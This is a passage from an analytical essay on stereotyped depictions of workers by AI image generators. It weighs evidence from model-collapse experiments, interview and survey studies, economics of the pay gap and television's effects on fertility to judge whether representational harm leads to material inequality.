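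Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested image generators over several rounds, training each one on its predecessor's output. With a collection of celebrity faces, the minority sex fell to 0 percent of the generated pictures. With FairFace, a race-balanced collection, the pictures deteriorated badly but the groups stayed balanced. Mixing in real data slowed the decline, as did choosing training pictures to keep the groups balanced. The minority sex disappeared when the generators were trained on generated faces alone, which is closer to the bottom row of the table than to anything a commercial developer would plan.

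The most direct test involving occupations used text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly retrained a small language model on biographies it had generated for people in 28 professions. They measured the difference in how well it recognised men's and women's professions from biographies written by humans.

When each generated biography began with a few lines from a real one, the gender gap score rose from 13.2 to 20.4 after four rounds and was 19.4 after five. When the model wrote whole biographies from examples, the score rose to 18.8 after two rounds and then fell back to 13.5. By then the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42 to 25 percent, about what guessing would produce, so it may have become less biased only because it had become worse overall.

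When AI models repeatedly describe and redraw pictures, the people shown can also change, even without any retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had one model describe a picture and another draw a new one from the description, then repeated the process with each new picture. The people came to look younger. In pictures of emotions, they also came to look more female, which we would not expect if the models simply defaulted to men. The experiment covered activities and emotions but not jobs.

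No published experiment appears to have retrained a large text-to-image model on its own pictures of workers. Stereotypes also haven't grown steadily stronger across released versions of such models, since the average gap for women shrank in the newest version of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested. Developers changed the data and the design between versions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training on generated pictures. The smaller gap does suggest that developers' decisions can outweigh that effect.

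### What generators add to stock photographs and search engines

Skewed pictures of workers existed long before image generators. Picture editors have always chosen one photograph from many, and the "surgeon" in a stock photograph was often a model. Metaxa and colleagues found that search engines have also underrepresented women.

People now make pictures with AI faster than any stock agency has ever produced them. In April 2025, OpenAI's Brad Lightcap said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million pictures with ChatGPT in just over a week. Most of these were probably for fun, and few are likely to have shown anyone at work.

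Generated pictures can also be more uniform than search results. A page of search results combines the work of many photographers, whose habits partly cancel out, but everyone who asks the same model for a scientist gets pictures with the same skew. The skew differs between models. Most of the surgeons FLUX drew were women, while several other models drew almost no women as surgeons. How uniform the pictures are across society therefore depends on how many people use each model.

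Much of the use of AI image generators is private. Researchers can collect search results or browse a stock library, but they can't see what millions of people generate. No editor reviews those pictures, though each may reach only one viewer.

Generators also make it easier to avoid a stereotype. A stock library has a picture of a woman welding only if someone photographed one, but a generator can make one for anyone who adds a word to the prompt. Users who don't add the word may get a more stereotyped picture than the one they would otherwise have used. If a publisher used to take the first photograph of a scientist from a search page and now takes the first image from SDXL, the chance of showing a woman falls from roughly 40 percent, going by Metaxa and colleagues' results, to 10 percent.

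## Whether representational harm leads to material inequality

A publisher who switches from image search results to pictures generated by SDXL will probably show fewer women scientists. Whether this makes any woman worse off depends partly on what counts as being worse off. Some writers think stereotyped pictures are unjust to women even if nobody acts on them. Others object because they expect the pictures to reduce women's employment and pay, which is a factual claim that needs evidence. Sceptics answer that any material effect must be tiny compared with those of childcare, schooling, pay structures and direct discrimination, and that worrying about pictures may distract people from those causes.

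### Stereotyping as a wrong in itself

The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in *From Redistribution to Recognition?* (1995) that disrespect is an injustice in its own right. She distinguished economic injustice, such as exploitation and poverty, from cultural injustice, which includes routine disparagement in stereotyped public images. She proposed redistribution as the remedy for the first and recognition for the second. Women and racial minorities suffer both kinds of injustice. On this view, a woman surgeon who is paid as much as her male colleagues can still object to a culture that treats surgery as men's work.

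In a later essay, *Rethinking Recognition* (2000), Fraser located the injustice in established cultural values that stop some people from taking part in social life as equals, rather than in hurt feelings or a damaged self-image. A woman surgeon who laughs off stereotypes still has a complaint if patients keep asking her when the doctor will arrive. Defining the injustice this way protects the complaint from the charge of oversensitivity, but the complaint then depends partly on evidence that pictures help to keep those values in place.

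Corvi and colleagues face the same difficulty. They hold that the harm occurs as soon as a system produces output that entrenches a social hierarchy, which they define as an arrangement that gives some people more power, status, resources and opportunities than others. If a picture makes such an arrangement more secure, at least one of those things should eventually be distributed differently than it would have been without the picture. If the picture never makes such a difference, "entrench" means only that it resembles the hierarchy.

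Chien and Danks argue that representational harm consists of changes in what people believe, feel and pay attention to, and that behaviour is only a symptom of those changes. Their example is a loan applicant whom an algorithm rates as a credit risk but still approves. The applicant loses no money but may think less of themselves. Chien and Danks also count it as a harm when a person considers fewer options. A boy who never thinks of nursing because every nurse he has seen is a woman would therefore be harmed, even though nobody turned him down for anything.

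Chien and Danks reject definitions of representational harm that look only at behaviour, but they still require an effect on somebody. They also criticise earlier definitions for linking a system's output to social inequality without making the causal claim explicit. They accept that an unflattering association can be legitimate. For example, an algorithm that links low education with poor creditworthiness may describe the economy correctly and help governments design better policy.

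In its purest form, the view is that a pattern of representation can be wrong even if it has no effects. Many people would call it wrong for a newspaper to illustrate every crime story with a picture of a Black man, even without evidence that the pictures influenced readers. But much of the objection is to the insult to Black men, and a picture of a competent male surgeon insults nobody. If anything is wrong in the surgeon case, it is the pattern across thousands of pictures, which no single user creates. The company that trained the model is the best candidate for blame, especially if it knows about the pattern and could easily change it.

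Someone who accepts all this still has to decide how serious the wrong is. Without considering consequences, it is hard to say whether a set of AI-generated images showing only male surgeons deserves as much attention as a hospital that underpays its female surgeons.

### Claims about inequality need evidence about inequality

Most papers on image generators refer to consequences. According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford argued in a 2017 keynote that the biases behind representational harm are at the root of *all* allocative harm. That is probably too strong. A lender that charges more in poor districts can disadvantage Black borrowers because more of them live there, even if its software doesn't depict anyone. Even if the segregation of those districts can be traced to racist beliefs, that origin is decades old and has little to do with the software.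 The more modest claim that depictions cause some unequal treatment is the one worth testing.

Researchers in a neighbouring field, the study of bias in software that processes written language, have rarely tested whether representational harm leads to material inequality. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers from that field. Thirty gave the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Sixteen percent of the papers mentioned an immediate harm such as stereotyping together with a distant one, usually an imagined effect on résumé screening. Many used the distant harm to justify their topic but did not measure it.

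The review covers text and stops in May 2020, but the introductions of papers on generated pictures, described earlier, follow much the same pattern.

Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers treat representational harms "as harmful in their own right" and state explicitly what is harmful, to whom and why. Their work therefore doesn't support the view that only material effects matter. A researcher can argue that stereotyping is wrong in itself, and needs evidence about hiring only if the argument relies on effects on hiring.

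That evidence could also help companies avoid spending effort on the wrong step. If pictures do harm mainly by changing recruiters' beliefs, an employer could protect applicants by giving recruiters accurate figures. But if the harm comes mainly from how pictures shape children's ambitions, textbook publishers matter far more than employers.

Still, demanding proof of every step before anyone acts would go too far. The field test of hiring described earlier might need 49,000 applications, and a test of career choices would take years. Fairly weak evidence can justify an easy remedy, such as a picture editor adding "woman" to every other prompt. A burdensome or coercive remedy, such as a legal quota for generated pictures, would need much stronger evidence.

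### What people feel and what they do

In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied mistakes in photo search, such as when someone searches a phone's album for "oven" and gets a picture of a woman with no oven in it. They measured both pragmatic harm, a change for the worse in how people think of or treat a group, and experiential harm, the bad feeling that a stereotype causes.

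The researchers first asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects people stereotypically associate with men or women. Only 13 objects, including handbags and ties, were marked as stereotypes by more than half the participants. Nobody marked the keyboard, although computer scientists had earlier cited software's tendency to detect keyboards near men as an example of gender bias. Researchers' own sense of what is stereotypical is therefore an unreliable guide to the public's.

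In the main experiment, 600 people looked at a page of search results from an imaginary album. Some saw women wrongly labelled as having ovens, some saw men with the same wrong label, and some saw women wrongly labelled as having bowls. Participants then answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, how warm and competent women are, and how they felt about women. They also tagged and captioned pictures, to test whether the stereotype affected their work. The researchers had expected an effect, but they found no significant differences in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour after allowing for the number of comparisons.

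With roughly 200 people in each group, the experiment had about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.28, and a lower chance after the correction for multiple comparisons. The result is therefore evidence against a moderate immediate effect, but a small one remains possible. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that such errors are harmless, because the effects may be too gradual for a survey to detect.

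The results for feelings were different. Another 100 people rated how personally harmful they found various errors, from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that fitted a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral errors (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.47). Men rated them 0.18 points higher, which could be due to chance. In a larger study of 300 people and 60 objects, which asked about feelings such as being upset or ashamed, the differences were 0.67 for women and 0.33 for men.

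A difference of one point out of nine is noticeable but modest. Participants also compared the errors side by side in a questionnaire about harm, which probably drew their attention to stereotypes they might have scrolled past on a phone. Mislabelled photographs also differ from generated pictures of workers. When a photograph of a woman is wrongly labelled with an oven, a female viewer may see a mistake about someone like her, but a generated picture of a male surgeon contains no obvious mistake.

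Wang and colleagues also give figures from Metaxa and colleagues' experiment that seem to weaken the case for a material effect. Increasing the share of women in search results raised people's estimates of women's share of an occupation by only about 5 percentage points, with great variation. The effect on how inclusive the occupation seemed was 0.146 on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.45, and interest in the occupation did not change. Women and men responded differently on inclusiveness, so the average may hide a real effect on women. But if interest doesn't change, a weaker sense of belonging may not stop many people from applying.

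Interviews give a better idea of what the harm feels like. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, showed 14 users of Stable Diffusion sets of 50 pictures made from prompts that matched their nationality or gender. A British woman had expected roughly equal numbers of men and women for "a person from the UK", but saw mostly men. A Canadian man of Asian descent identified with none of the Canadians pictured, and called the omission "pretty sad". A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh said of her people, "We're small but we're there", but saw none of them in the pictures.

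A Venezuelan woman reacted most angrily and was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the task. Eight of the 50 pictures for "a woman from Venezuela" were black squares, which Stable Diffusion substitutes for pictures it classifies as sexually explicit, and several others were sexualised.

An Indian man who lives in a city thought it reasonable for most pictures of Indians to show rural life, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had still expected one or two of the 50 to show people like himself. Many women surgeons might similarly accept that most surgeons are men but still object to a model that draws 500 surgeons without including any women.

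These interviews are evidence that some people feel demeaned or left out, but they can't show how many. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed only one or two people per country, asked them directly whether they saw themselves in the pictures, and used no prompts about jobs. The study's 133 other participants ranked pictures of "a person" by how closely the pictures matched their expectations, which measures surprise more than harm.

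Feelings are also an awkward standard for deciding which pictures to change. In Wang and colleagues' larger study, men were more upset when software wrongly detected lipstick or a skirt on a man than on a woman. They suggest that this may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that designers should give it less weight if so. They may be right, but counting women's distress while discounting men's requires a reason other than the distress itself. Fraser's test of whether a depiction helps to keep a group from taking part as equals provides such a reason, but applying it requires evidence of the depiction's effects.

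### Are pictures a distraction from bigger causes?

The economist Claudia Goldin calculated in 2014 that most of the gap between American men's and women's earnings lies within occupations. Women doctors earn less than men doctors, for instance, partly because many jobs pay disproportionately well for long and inflexible hours. Spreading women and men evenly across all occupations would therefore leave most of the gap in place. This seriously weakens the argument that generated pictures of workers lead to material inequality, because that argument is largely about who enters which occupation.

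Care work also has a large effect on earnings. Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Jakob Søgaard found in 2019 that having children lowered Danish women's earnings by about 20 percent relative to men's in the long run. By 2013, children accounted for around 80 percent of Denmark's remaining gender gap in earnings.

Schooling and discrimination matter more for race and class. In 2016, Kirabo Jackson, Rucker Johnson and Claudia Persico estimated that spending 10 percent more on American pupils throughout their 12 years of school raised their adult wages by about 7 percent. For a 2022 study, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent around 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly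 half of the gap. Regulators could investigate those companies, which would address discrimination more directly than changing the pictures their recruiters see.

The sorting of people into jobs still matters. Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn found that differences in occupation accounted for about a third of the American gender gap in hourly pay in 2010, when women working full-time earned about 79 percent as much as men. But pictures could explain only part of that third. Nobody knows how much of the sorting they cause. If it were 2 percent, they would explain about 0.7 percent of the gap, or roughly a seventh of a cent for each dollar men earn.

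Some critics go further and argue that attention to representation takes the place of action on material inequality. In *The Trouble with Diversity* (2006), the literary scholar Walter Benn Michaels argued that American institutions celebrate diversity partly because this lets them ignore economic inequality. Although Fraser defended recognition as a matter of justice, she had given a related warning in 2000 that struggles over identity were displacing struggles over redistribution. Both wrote long before text-to-image models existed, but their concern also applies to generated images, because an employer can quickly fill its recruitment website with pictures of women engineers without promoting any of the women engineers it employs.

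*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges a similar criticism of technical research on fairness, that it takes the status quo for granted and "fails to address deeper patterns of injustice and inequality". It argues that such research can still be useful, for example by drawing public attention to an old problem through a new technology. News stories about an image generator that draws no women surgeons might lead some readers to ask why so few surgeons are women, but they might equally leave readers thinking that the problem is the software.

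No study appears to have measured whether concern about stereotyped images reduces support for childcare, fair pay or action against discrimination. Different people often work on these problems. For example, the engineers who adjust an image model's output do not usually decide parental leave policy. Work on images could more plausibly displace other efforts within an organisation that has a single equality budget, or where balanced images let managers believe they have already done their part.

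A better reply to the sceptics is that the cultural and economic causes of inequality are hard to separate. Beliefs about who should look after children probably affect which parent cuts their working hours, and beliefs about who suits a job may affect whom managers promote. If images sustain these beliefs, they also contribute to the inequality caused by care work and discrimination.

But the influence also runs from jobs to beliefs. India reserved the post of village council leader for women in randomly selected villages. In 2012, Lori Beaman and colleagues reported that in West Bengal, after the post had been reserved in two elections, the gap between adolescent boys' and girls' educational attainment disappeared and the gap in their aspirations shrank by about a third. On this evidence, a reformer who could change either who holds a job or how it is pictured should start with who holds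 it.

### When television changed how people lived

The best evidence that portrayals can alter material outcomes comes from television. Brazilian soap operas (*novelas*) showed families much smaller than real ones. In a sample of novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72 percent of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21 percent had only one. The network Globo, which made nearly all of them, reached different parts of the country in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used these differences in timing to estimate the effect of the novelas on the number of children women had.

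La Ferrara and colleagues used census data from 1970 to 1991 and found that fertility was significantly lower in areas that received Globo. A woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 5 percent, roughly the drop expected from 1.6 more years of schooling. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that many women decided to stop having children earlier.

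The researchers checked whether Globo had expanded first into richer or more modern areas, where fertility was falling anyway, and found no sign that this explained the result. They also found evidence that the stories mattered, not just the arrival of television. Parents in areas with Globo were much more likely to name their children after characters in that year's novelas.

In *The Power of TV* (2009), Jensen and Oster followed rural Indian villages as some gained cable television in the early 2000s. According to NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), measures of women's autonomy rose in villages that gained cable, and women there found wife beating acceptable in fewer situations and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Some of these changes were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education.

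Several of these outcomes are answers to survey questions, and people who watch urban television may learn which answers sound modern without changing how they live. This is less of a concern for the fall in fertility. The evidence on education is weaker. The 2007 working paper reported that more girls enrolled in school, but the published version, *The Power of TV* (2009), calls the evidence on enrolment only "suggestive".

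A later American case shows how hard such studies are. In 2015, Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine estimated that the reality programme *16 and Pregnant* had reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent within 18 months. David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner reanalysed the data and argued that birth rates had already been moving differently in areas where more people watched the channel, so the programme may have had little to do with the fall. The Brazilian and Indian studies rely on a similar comparison, but have the advantage that some places had no access at all.

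If the results are right, fictional portrayals can change decisions as important as how many children to have across a whole population. No experiment on generated images has shown as much. But several differences make it risky to apply the results to still images.

- **Time and story.** Viewers spent hours each week with characters whose choices had consequences. A stock picture of an engineer gets a glance and has no plot.
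- **Novelty.** Novelas and cable programmes showed rural viewers a way of life unlike their own. Stereotyped pictures mostly show people what they already expect, so they should teach them less.
- **Shared viewing.** Whole villages gained access together, and neighbours could talk about the same programmes. People usually see different generated pictures, often alone.
- **Outcomes.** The clearest results concern family size. Having fewer children may well have helped women to earn more, but neither study provides good evidence on the jobs they went on to do.

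In both countries, portrayals on television seem to have moved people away from traditional roles. This supports the idea that unfamiliar examples can widen people's choices, as some of the trials of role models did. It is weaker evidence that more images of a familiar kind will narrow those choices. The closest parallel to stereotyped AI images would be a place where television replaced varied local examples of working women with stereotyped ones, and neither study examined such a place.

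Generated video could remove some of these differences. A chatbot that tells a child a new illustrated story every night, always with the same kind of hero, would be more like a novela than a stock photograph.

### Small effects on many people

Defenders of the causal argument often say that a small effect can still matter if it reaches millions of people. Psychologists debated the same point about the Implicit Association Test. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues combined studies of racial and ethnic bias and found an average correlation of about 0.15 between people's test scores and measures of discrimination, which means the scores account for about 2 percent of the variation in those measures.

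Anthony Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek replied in 2015 that effects of this size can have large consequences for society if they affect very many people at once or the same person repeatedly. Both conditions could apply to pictures of workers, because millions of people see them and a woman may face dozens of recruiters and managers over a career.

A 1996 computer simulation by Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich shows how a small bias can add up over repeated promotions. They modelled a company with eight levels that promoted the employees with the highest performance scores. The scores slightly favoured men, with sex explaining 1 percent of the variation, equivalent to a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations between men's and women's average scores. After many rounds of promotion, women held only 35 percent of the top-level posts.

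Oswald and colleagues replied to Greenwald's team the same year, in a paper whose title calls the effects "of unknown societal significance". They objected that the laboratory measures often had little in common with real discrimination, and that Greenwald's team had assumed that small effects add up without showing it. The simulation also assumes this, because its programmers made it favour men at every promotion and never let the bias fade.

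Each of those assumptions is doubtful for pictures. Some generators show mostly women in jobs where others show mostly men, so their effects could partly cancel out. Recruiters also meet real applicants, whose records may correct a false impression. But if most of the pictures people see are skewed in the same direction, there is no reason to expect chance to cancel their effects.

A simple multiplication shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose that stereotyped pictures lower recruiters' estimates of women's share of a profession by 5 percentage points, about the size of the shift in Metaxa and colleagues' experiment. Suppose also that a tenth of this shift reaches recruiters' choices. The tenth is invented, because no study has measured it. Recruiters would then choose women 0.5 percentage points less often:

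changed decisions = number of decisions × shift in belief × fraction that reaches choices

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5,000

The table shows what happens to the 5,000 under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Fall in how often recruiters choose women | Changed decisions per million |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 points | 5,000 |
| Half of the effect fades before the decision | 0.25 points | 2,500 |
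| Only one recruiter in five has seen such pictures | 0.1 points | 1,000 |
| Nine-tenths of the effect fades | 0.05 points | 500 |
| One in five has seen them, and nine-tenths fades | 0.01 points | 100 |
| The shift in belief never reaches choices | 0 | 0 |

Wide exposure to the pictures can multiply a small effect, but it can't make up for a step in the causal chain that has no effect. Forscher and colleagues found no evidence that changes in automatic associations caused changes in behaviour. If such changes really don't affect behaviour, pictures could affect hiring only by other routes, such as recruiters' conscious beliefs.

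Fading matters less if people keep seeing new pictures. Suppose a recruiter sees a similar set every day, and half of the effect wears off before the next one. Measured right after each new set, the total effect approaches twice that of a single set (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), or 10,000 changed decisions per million. If nine-tenths wears off each day, the total is only about 11 percent higher than after one set. Both calculations assume that every new set adds as much as the first, which is unlikely.

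The same 5,000 decisions can seem like many or few. If every decision were a choice between a woman and an equally good man, women would get 495,000 of the million jobs instead of 500,000. The other 5,000 women would each miss out on a job they would otherwise have got, although many would soon find another. Each woman's chance of being hired would fall from 50 to 49.5 percent, a smaller change than many other chance factors in an interview can cause.

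An effect of that size would also be almost impossible to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 49.5 percent, or 5,000 changed decisions per million, researchers would need about 157,000 decisions by recruiters who had seen stereotyped pictures and as many by recruiters who had not. Existing experiments, with a few hundred participants each, are too small to detect it.
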